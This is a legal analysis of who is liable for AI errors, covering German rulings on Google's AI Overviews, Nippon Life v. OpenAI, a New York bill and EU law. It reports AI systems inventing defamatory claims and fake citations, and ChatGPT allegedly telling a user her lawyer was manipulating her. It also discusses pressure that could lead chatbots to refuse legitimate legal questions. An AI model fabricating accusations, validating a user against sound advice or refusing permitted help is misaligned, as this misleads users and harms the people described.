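| Answer | Linked pages support it | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 400 |
| Correct | No | 510 |
| Wrong | Assumed not | 90 |

A reader who opens the links will find support for about 400 answers. The links don't back up the other 600, but 85% of those are correct anyway. Finding no support raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 9% to 15%, so after several minutes of checking, the reader still doesn't know whether to believe it.

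The table assumes that no linked page supports a wrong answer, but some will, because web pages contain mistakes too. Checking the links would then give the reader false confidence. A lack of support in the linked pages is also a stronger warning in some cases than in others. Someone who opened the law firm's article would have noticed that it was about another business, and would have had good reason to distrust an accusation of fraud.

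The Decoder calculates that, at Google's search volume, a 9% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers every hour. This estimate holds only if the test questions were about as hard as ordinary searches. Google has also released newer models since the test, so the current rate may be lower. The test also doesn't show how often overviews make false accusations against real people or companies, which are probably much rarer than wrong dates or figures. Google responded to the ruling by saying that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate. The test is consistent with that, but high average accuracy doesn't help a company that the AI has confused with a fraudster.

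### When Google has to check

The court found that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting their authors. This is a major difference from ordinary search, where Google would have to investigate a business to find out whether a law firm's article about it is true. Google only has to read the article to see whether it supports an accusation against Verlagshaus24. Software could have searched the text for the publishers' names and found that they did not appear.

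Comparing an overview with its sources tests whether Google's AI has added something, which was the problem in Munich. Other errors would be harder to catch this way. An overview may draw a false conclusion from accurate facts on several pages. And if it repeats a false accusation from a newspaper, the comparison won't reveal the error, because the two will match.

The court did not clearly decide whether Google must make this comparison before anybody complains. By classifying Google as a direct interferer, it suggested that Google is responsible from the first time an overview appears. But it also wrote that Google might have to check only after a complaint, and it left the point undecided because the publishers had complained through two channels. It rejected Google's view that only obvious violations count, so Google has to examine a complaint even if the error isn't clear at first glance.

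Requiring Google to act only after a complaint would cost Google less, but it would protect people less than the same rule does for ordinary web pages. The AI can write a different text for each search, so the person it describes may never see the false version and therefore never complain.

### What the publishers won and lost

The order forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court refused to limit the order to Germany. Google argued that the order was unnecessary because the texts no longer appeared. The court disagreed because Google hadn't signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and its algorithms might produce the same claims again.

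The publishers lost on two statements. The first, which appeared in one overview, was that they worked with a particular debt collection firm. The court didn't consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers' sworn statement didn't address it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that sentence, and the court would not forbid a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs, and Google the other 80%.

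The publishers asked only for an order to stop the statements, so they received no money for any lost sales. The ruling therefore differs less from *Walters* than it may seem, because Mark Walters sought damages and had to show that OpenAI was at fault. The Munich publishers didn't have to show fault, but they normally would if they sued for damages.

The ruling is also preliminary. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported Google's plan to appeal on 12 June. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google objected that the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. This fairly describes the court's second reason, which depended on claims the AI had invented. The first reason is much broader, because every AI Overview restates its sources in new words.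 On appeal, Google's best hope may be to limit the ruling to invented claims.

German procedure doesn't allow parties to appeal a preliminary injunction to the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. The court could therefore consider this dispute only if the parties also fought a full lawsuit.

### Other German rulings

German courts have decided several other cases about false or unwelcome AI answers, under different areas of law.

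| Court and date | Type of claim | AI output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Competition law | AI Overview | Liability possible in principle, but the overview wasn't false |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Personality rights | A chatbot's invention | Operator responsible |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | Unfair competition | Aesthetify's chatbot on its doctors' qualifications | Business responsible |
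| Munich, 28 May 2026 | A company's personality rights | AI Overviews | Google responsible |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | Trademarks and unfair competition | AI Overviews and AI Mode on perfume imitations | Google not responsible |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | Personality rights | AI Mode on a doctor | Google responsible |

*Personality rights* protect a person's reputation, among other things, and companies have a similar right. In these cases, the court has to decide whether the statement is false and who is responsible for it. Competition law can also apply. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the Frankfurt court treated false AI texts as a possible obstruction of the companies they describe, which would let those companies use antitrust law against Google. The Hamm case was simpler in one way, because Aesthetify's chatbot was describing the company's own doctors.

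Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for its AI's statements, though he leaves out the Berlin ruling. He expects the Federal Court of Justice to return to the question in the appeal that the Hamm court allowed. But the Federal Court could uphold the Hamm ruling by holding a business responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers, without deciding the question for search engines.

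LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court, ruled four days after the Munich court. A perfume company complained that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its brands when people asked for them. AI Mode is a separate part of Google's search where people can ask the AI questions and follow-up questions. The court dismissed the claim. It described the AI texts as merely a new format for search results and thought an ordinary user would understand this without a disclaimer.

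The type of claim explains most of the difference in outcome. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The Berlin court found that Google was only summarising pages where others had compared the perfumes. Nobody would think Google was selling the imitations. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller don't compete.

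The facts also differed. In the Berlin case, the comparisons came from the linked pages and weren't invented by the AI. The perfume company could also try suing the sellers who had made them, whereas the Munich publishers had nobody else to sue. So only the first of the Munich court's three reasons, that the AI writes its own text, could have helped the perfume company.

The two courts do disagree on that reason. The Munich court found that readers see a statement by Google, which controls the algorithms that produce it. According to the Berlin court, readers see other people's content in a new form, and Google has no decisive influence on what it contains. The type of claim doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because both courts were describing the same product and the same ordinary user. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, notes that both considered it important whether readers take the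 output as the provider's own statement. Google can cite the Berlin court's view in its appeal.

The Decoder goes further and reports that the Berlin court gave Google only the limited liability of an indirect contributor, but the court didn't decide that. The perfume company had made clear that it wasn't accusing Google of failing to act after a complaint, so the court didn't need to rule on what Google would have to do after one.

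### The doctor in Aachen

The Aachen court followed the Munich ruling. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a professor who had been a senior doctor at a university hospital until June 2026. On 28 August a colleague told him what AI Mode produced in a search for his name and the German word for a suspension from work. The answer said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this concerned another former professor.

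The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action, and it still refused after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. The court issued its order nine days later. It relied on the Munich court's reasoning that AI search makes new statements, which Google can compare with the sources. It also stressed that Google had known about the error and had declined to correct it. Like the Munich ruling, the order was preliminary. Because Google had already received complaints, the order doesn't settle whether Google had to check before the doctor wrote.

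The Aachen court wrote that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This unusual check would be quick and cheap, and it might have worked here, since the sources concerned a different man. But a model's agreement is weak evidence by itself. A model may retract a correct answer in response to a confident complaint, so a professor who really had a conviction could get a true statement removed by denying it. Google would do better to have the model find the passage that supports each accusation and have a person confirm that it concerns the right professor.

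## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: legal advice to a user who is not a lawyer

On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life, an American insurer with a Japanese parent company, sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago, claiming that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman who buried the insurer in pointless court filings (Nippon Life, 2026). The insurer objects to what ChatGPT helped another person do, whereas the publishers in Munich and the doctor in Aachen objected to what Google's AI told other people. The account of the woman's conversations with ChatGPT comes from Nippon, and the court hasn't decided whether it is accurate.

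### What Nippon alleges

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. In 2019, Nippon approved her claim for problems with her hands and elbows, but it stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer counted as disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims over the policy, and the court dismissed the case *with prejudice*, meaning she couldn't bring it again.

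A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that there were no such errors, and that her signed release and the dismissal ruled out reopening the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was gaslighting her and trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and turned to ChatGPT for legal help.

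ChatGPT drafted a motion arguing that the user's lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards. She filed it on 22 January 2025, then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena, and eight notices and statements. On 13 February the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". In March she added Nippon to a second lawsuit, against two other companies. By Nippon's count, she has since filed 44 motions and similar papers in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof, all with ChatGPT's help.

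One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*. Nippon looked up the reference and found a case about unpaid overtime. When Nippon asked ChatGPT if it knew *Carr*, ChatGPT said yes and gave the same reference and year, so asking again would have reassured a user. Another filing blamed Nippon for action by Japanese regulators that, if it happened at all, concerned Nippon's parent company.

*Carr* is the only invented case the complaint identifies. Most of the harm Nippon describes came from the number of filings and arguments that a lawyer would have known were hopeless, so a citation checker would have prevented little of it. Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

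### The three claims and OpenAI's reply

| Claim | What it means | How Nippon applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | Deliberately getting someone to break a contract | Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and it drafted the motion that breached it |
| Abuse of process | Using court procedures for an improper purpose, such as harassment | Dela Torre filed papers out of anger, and ChatGPT helped her |
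| Unlicensed practice of law | Providing legal services without a licence | ChatGPT gave legal advice, did research and drafted court papers |

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that only a person with legal knowledge can practise law, and that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could decide whether her arguments were appropriate. According to the summary in Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI says Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

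Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of taking inconsistent positions, because it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice". The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms can help people even though it has no knowledge. Unlike such a book, however, ChatGPT can read a lawyer's letter and tell his client that he is manipulating her.

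The first two claims depend on what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon replied that OpenAI had shown its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. This seems to be the weakest part of the case. Software that scans chats for abuse doesn't necessarily make anyone at OpenAI aware of one settlement in Illinois. Before she asked ChatGPT about the settlement, Dela Torre had also told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge it, which makes it harder to show that ChatGPT induced her to. And the complaint infers her wish to harass Nippon from the filings, without describing any conversation in which she told ChatGPT about that wish.

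The licensing claim doesn't have this problem. Illinois courts count drafting court papers and giving legal advice as practising law, and Kalish thinks a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon relies on a nineteenth-century statute written for unlicensed individuals, rather than Illinois's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which looks like a better fit.

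A win on this claim would also do little to establish who is responsible for errors. Practising law without a licence is illegal even when the advice is right, so Nippon could have brought the same claim if ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that her lawyer was right about the release.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there has been no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion since.

### What OpenAI's terms ask of users

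OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect in January, tell individual users much the same as its contracts tell businesses: "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Users also agree not to treat answers as "a substitute for professional advice". If an answer harms them anyway, OpenAI limits what it owes to $100 or the amount they paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. For someone who pays $20 a month, that comes to $240. (Dela Torre started using ChatGPT for her case a year before this version took effect.)

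These terms bind only users, and Nippon never agreed to them, so the cap doesn't limit its claim. OpenAI can still cite the warnings as evidence that it didn't encourage anyone to rely on ChatGPT in court.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's separate usage policies barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Nippon treats this as a new rule and argues that OpenAI had knowingly allowed legal advice until then. That argument looks mistaken, because PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded* describes archived screenshots from March 2025 that show the same restriction. ChatGPT still drafted contracts and gave legal advice after the October update, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted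 there, thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

OpenAI changed the wording of its *Usage policies* (2026) again, effective 20 November. They now forbid customers to build or offer AI tools that give *other people* such advice without a professional's involvement. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her own lawsuit no longer seems to break this rule. ChatGPT can answer her without involving a lawyer, although a legal start-up that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model would need to involve one to answer the same question.

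### Why the user was badly placed to check

Dela Torre had no legal training. She could have searched for *Carr v. Gateway* and noticed that the reference led to a different case, but recognising that her motion was hopeless took legal judgement. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor quoted in Pierga's *GPT, Esquire* (2026), says AI can produce arguments in the form courts expect that look convincing even when they are factually wrong. People filing such papers therefore have less reason to take polish as a sign that the argument is sound.

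She did have one good check, though, because her lawyer had told her that the case could not be reopened, and the judge later agreed. If Nippon's account is right, she dismissed that advice after reading in ChatGPT's answer that her lawyer was manipulating her. Terms that tell users to consult a professional do little good when the model's answers turn a user against the one she has. Dela Torre also told a court that ChatGPT was designed to help people like her who have no lawyer, so she didn't see it as OpenAI's terms describe it.

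From 13 February 2025, however, she also had the judge's ruling. Most of the filings Nippon complains about came later, so it is hard to blame them on an error she could not have discovered. This supports OpenAI's argument that she was responsible for the misuse.

Dela Torre did not have a lawyer's professional duty to verify citations, but Rule 11 applies to anyone who signs a court filing. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, decided not to punish a self-represented man it suspected of citing invented cases, but reminded others in his position that "Accuracy and honesty matter." Other courts have been stricter. Pierga describes fines of $10,000 in Missouri and $2,900 in Michigan for people who represented themselves and filed invented material.

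Fines like these may make people more careful, but they would not cover $300,000 in legal costs. Dela Torre has described herself in court papers as impoverished, so she probably couldn't pay them either. The judge rejected the motion to reopen within about three weeks, but Nippon still had to pay lawyers to respond to the filings, so a judge's ability to deal with bad arguments doesn't fully answer its complaint. Holding only the user responsible would in practice leave Nippon with the loss. OpenAI could easily pay, but it didn't decide to file anything.

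### When the user is the one harmed

In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he claims that the advice was dangerous, inaccurate and often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

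His injury was physical, which American law compensates more readily than an insurer's legal bills. He also doesn't have to explain why OpenAI should pay for somebody else's decisions. But OpenAI can argue that he should have seen a doctor sooner, and it can try to hold him to its terms, which include the limit on damages and a clause that sends most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days.

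If his account is true, telling him to check the advice would have helped little, because the obvious way to check was to see a doctor, and the advice allegedly led him to put that off.

### New York's bill on licensed advice

A bill in New York, S7263, would make companies liable without proof that they intended harm. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains that the bill would bar a chatbot's "proprietor" from providing "substantive" responses or advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave them. The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but a developer that only licenses the technology to others is exempt. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT, while a tenants' charity that built a legal chatbot on OpenAI's model would be responsible for its own chatbot.

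Under the bill, people could sue for their actual losses, and for legal costs if the violation was wilful. The law firm Dechert says the proprietor would have to tell users they were dealing with an AI, but that doing so would not protect it from liability. The bill reached the Senate floor on 4 March, the day Nippon sued. The Senate didn't pass it, and sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

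New York's legislature did pass a much milder bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she objected to a single rule for every context, including artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, and thought the bill might violate free-speech protections.

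S7263 would in effect make chatbots decline questions based on their subject rather than on how uncertain the model is about the answer. A model that declines every substantive legal question also withholds correct answers, including simple ones that a person could have used safely.

### What people would lose

That loss would fall mainly on people who can't afford a professional. Pierga reports that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves. Perlin thinks that AI, on balance, gives effective access to the legal system to people who would otherwise lack it.

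Developers would have strong reasons to withdraw this help if they had to pay for every serious mistake. One loss the size of Nippon's would use up a year of $20 monthly payments from 1,250 subscribers. OpenAI would earn nothing extra from a tenant who kept her home because ChatGPT explained a deadline correctly. A developer may therefore refuse legal questions even when its model's answers do far more good than harm.

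This objection is persuasive against making developers pay for every error, but it doesn't justify protecting them from all liability. Poor advice also hurts the people it is supposed to help, as the fines in Missouri and Michigan show. And Dela Torre had an alternative to ChatGPT, since her lawyer had already given her the right answer for her case.

Courts can provide some help. Alaska's court system has worked with a company on a legal chatbot for people without lawyers, and it trains clerks and librarians to point AI users to reliable sources. But many courts lack the money and staff to do this. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, expects people without lawyers to keep using ChatGPT for legal advice whatever OpenAI's policies say.

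Users who are not lawyers could lose useful help if the law does not distinguish careless help from help in general. The most useful thing ChatGPT could have told Dela Torre was that her lawyer appeared to be right, because the release she had signed probably barred her motion. That would have been tailored legal advice, which Nippon wants the court to stop OpenAI from giving in Illinois.

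## European Union law: duties for developers, deployers and human overseers

The courts in Chicago, Munich and Hangzhou had to decide who was responsible after an AI system allegedly caused harm. The EU's AI Act sets out in advance what companies must do about errors, though its strictest rules cover only *high-risk* systems. A second law, the revised Product Liability Directive, determines when a developer must compensate someone injured by its product.

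A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act, for which the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on the purpose the developer specifies, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

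### What the developer of a high-risk system owes

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also include information to help the deployer interpret the system's output.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the developer state that level in the instructions, but sets no figure. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) identifies open questions about applying both articles, which arise because the Act covers so many techniques and uses. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for sorting job applications could be disastrous in one that reads cancer scans.

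Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The developer can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, and override or stop it.

Article 14 also requires the developer to supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this as a duty to enable awareness. That is a modest goal, and a developer might meet it with a paragraph in the manual. Flawed advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course.

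The requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is more demanding. If tests showed that trained staff missed most of a system's errors, the developer would struggle to argue that those staff could oversee it effectively, even if they were well aware of automation bias.

### What the deployer owes

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

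"Support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time to check outputs, but the article sets no minimum. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the developer's oversight measures. A developer that knows how long a proper check takes could state this in the instructions, which would make it easier to fault a deployer that allowed much less time.

Companies must also take measures to support their staff's *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they need not guarantee any particular level.

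The Act's obligations for deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Does a system have to flag a doubtful output?

Articles 13 to 15 do not expressly require a system to mark outputs that are likely to be wrong. A declared accuracy rate, like a general warning, applies equally to every output, so it does not identify which ones are likely to be wrong.

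A lawyer could still try to derive a duty to flag from the general wording. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret it correctly. If a system is barely more than 50% confident that a scan is clear, a radiologist who sees only the word "clear" arguably can't interpret the output correctly or use it appropriately.

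This argument is hard to support from the text. Article 13's fairly detailed list of what the instructions must contain does not include warnings about individual outputs. Lawmakers also explicitly required a check on individual outputs elsewhere in the Act. Under Article 14, if a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer generally may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.) The Act has no similar rule for a diagnosis or a credit score.

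The Act currently encourages developers to have their systems indicate uncertainty, but does not clearly require it. A duty to do so could still emerge from technical standards or from the guidelines the Commission must write on these articles.

### Everyday chatbots

A shop's customer-service chatbot is not normally high-risk, and neither is ChatGPT when someone asks it about a university or a refund. The developers and deployers of such chatbots therefore don't have the duties in Articles 13 to 15 and 26.

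They do have to follow Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says that developers must design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* lists customer-service chatbots, AI assistants and AI companions among the systems that the first rule covers. Both measures show that a machine produced the text, but not whether the text is true. The coat shop could comply while its chatbot kept telling customers that they had 60 days.

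Article 50 requires deployers that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control. This gives some publishers a reason to check the text, because a news site can avoid the disclosure by having an editor review the article.

The Commission enforces the Act's separate rules for the general-purpose models behind these products. National law also applies, and the Munich court held Google responsible for AI Overviews even though Google had labelled them as AI.

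A business can also turn an everyday chatbot into a high-risk system. If a hospital set up a general chatbot to diagnose patients, it would normally take over the developer's duties under Article 25. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help, for example by telling the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes". But it doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the hospital would then have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

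### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation sets these dates.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
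| High-risk systems for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

High-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply to them are mostly exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a developer that sells one unit in July 2028 can keep selling identical units after the rules take effect. This gives developers some reason to leave an old design alone, even when a new feature, such as a warning on doubtful outputs, would make it safer.

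The duties for medical devices may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A *Corrigendum* (2026) changed the date in May from the original 9 December. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to earlier products.

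Software now counts as a product under the directive, whether or not it comes with a physical device. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's preamble treats developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways.

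First, someone who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

Second, the court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

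Third, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so the cap in OpenAI's terms of use would not restrict a claim under the directive. One of a company's defences is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict or remove this defence.

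### Which losses the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property that people use only for work, and data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. It covers only losses suffered by individuals, so a company can't claim for its own losses.

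Many of the losses in earlier cases would therefore fall outside it, even if they had happened in the EU.

| Loss | Within the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The coat buyer's £200 refund | No | She lost money without any injury or damage to property |
| The Munich publishers' reputation | No | Reputation isn't on the list, and the publishers are companies |
| Nippon's legal costs | No | They are purely financial, and Nippon is a company |
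| The Florida pastor's embolism | Yes, if a defect caused it | Physical injury |
| Family photographs that an AI agent deletes | Yes, if a defect caused it | Data for private use |

Financial losses are covered only when they result from a covered injury. Someone who can't work because they were injured by following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice could claim lost wages, but someone who lost a job because a chatbot falsely called them an embezzler could not.

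Even someone physically injured after relying on a chatbot's wrong answer may not be able to hold the developer liable under the directive. Its preamble states that information is not a product, so the developer could argue that the answer was bad information rather than a defect in software. The courts will have to decide whether that defence succeeds. It would be a good one for the publisher of an e-book, but it is less convincing for a chatbot developer, whose software composes each answer and could be defective in how it does so.

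### Which countries have adopted it

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had draft laws, and Reed Smith expected Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In September, Baird (2026) also counted three states with completed laws and twelve with drafts.

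A directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to rely on the older national rules at first, though courts there should interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier to obtain a presumption, but the directive doesn't clearly allow this variation. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the Commission for guidance on how courts should apply the presumptions.

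### A hospital's system misses a tumour

Suppose a hospital scans a patient's lungs in 2029 and analyses the scan with a diagnostic system that first went on sale in September 2028, so both laws apply. The system reports "no suspicious finding" without flagging any uncertainty. A radiologist reviews the scan, agrees, and sends the patient home. Ten months later, another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan and is now harder to treat.

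According to its instructions, the system finds 92% of tumours and correctly clears 90% of healthy scans. If 100 of every 10,000 scans show a tumour, the system will clear 8,918 scans and miss a tumour in eight of them. The instructions warn the radiologist that the system misses some tumours, but she has little reason to doubt any particular "clear" result, because only about one in 1,100 is wrong.

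| Party | What it owed | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete instructions, appropriate accuracy, and a design that people can oversee effectively | It knew that the system often missed tumours near the heart but left this out of the instructions |
| Hospital | A competent radiologist with training, authority and support, and monitoring of the system | It gave her 30 seconds per scan |
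| Radiologist | Reasonable professional care, under national law | A careful colleague would have seen the tumour |
| Patient | Nothing | None |

The AI Act doesn't itself compensate the patient, because public authorities enforce it, but a breach can help her in court. If she shows that the developer omitted the weakness near the heart, she can argue that the developer broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court must therefore presume a defect.

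The patient can sue the developer under the Product Liability Directive without proving carelessness. She could ask the court to order the developer to disclose its test results, including any confidence score that the system calculated but didn't display.

The developer would reply that no system finds every tumour and that it disclosed this in the instructions. This is a serious argument, because one miss by a system with a declared miss rate of 8% isn't obviously a defect. The patient could point out that courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and a system for finding cancer early is arguably such a product.

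She could also argue that people are entitled to expect a warning when the system is unsure. A rival product that flags doubtful scans wouldn't prove this by itself, because the directive doesn't treat a product as defective solely because a better one exists. Her argument would be much stronger if she could prove that the developer's system had rated this scan as doubtful and hidden the rating.

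Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else contributed to the harm, so the developer couldn't lower what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. If the delay in treatment cost her €100,000, she could claim all of it from the developer, which could then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. The directive lets a court reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, but this patient had no way to check the scan.

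She would also have to show that the defect caused her injury. The tumour would have been there anyway, so her claim is for the harm caused by the ten-month delay. If the alleged defect is the missing warning, the developer may argue that the radiologist would have cleared the scan even if the system had given one.

The directive doesn't normally cover the hospital unless the hospital built or substantially modified the system. She can still sue the hospital under national law, usually for negligence or breach of contract, but would generally have to show that the hospital or the radiologist was at fault. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions don't apply to that claim.

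She may also lack evidence. The hospital must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to their purpose, and for at least six months, but she learned about the tumour after ten months. If the hospital kept the logs for only six months, it would have deleted the record of what the system reported. She might not even know that AI was involved. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about a high-risk system only when it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act, and this system is high-risk because it is a medical device.

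If the court finds no defect and decides that a careful radiologist could also have missed the tumour, the patient will probably receive no compensation from either of them.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A third law, the AI Liability Directive, might have made it easier to prove fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022, alongside the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. Because it covered fault-based claims, it could have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes.

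The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposal on AI liability because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

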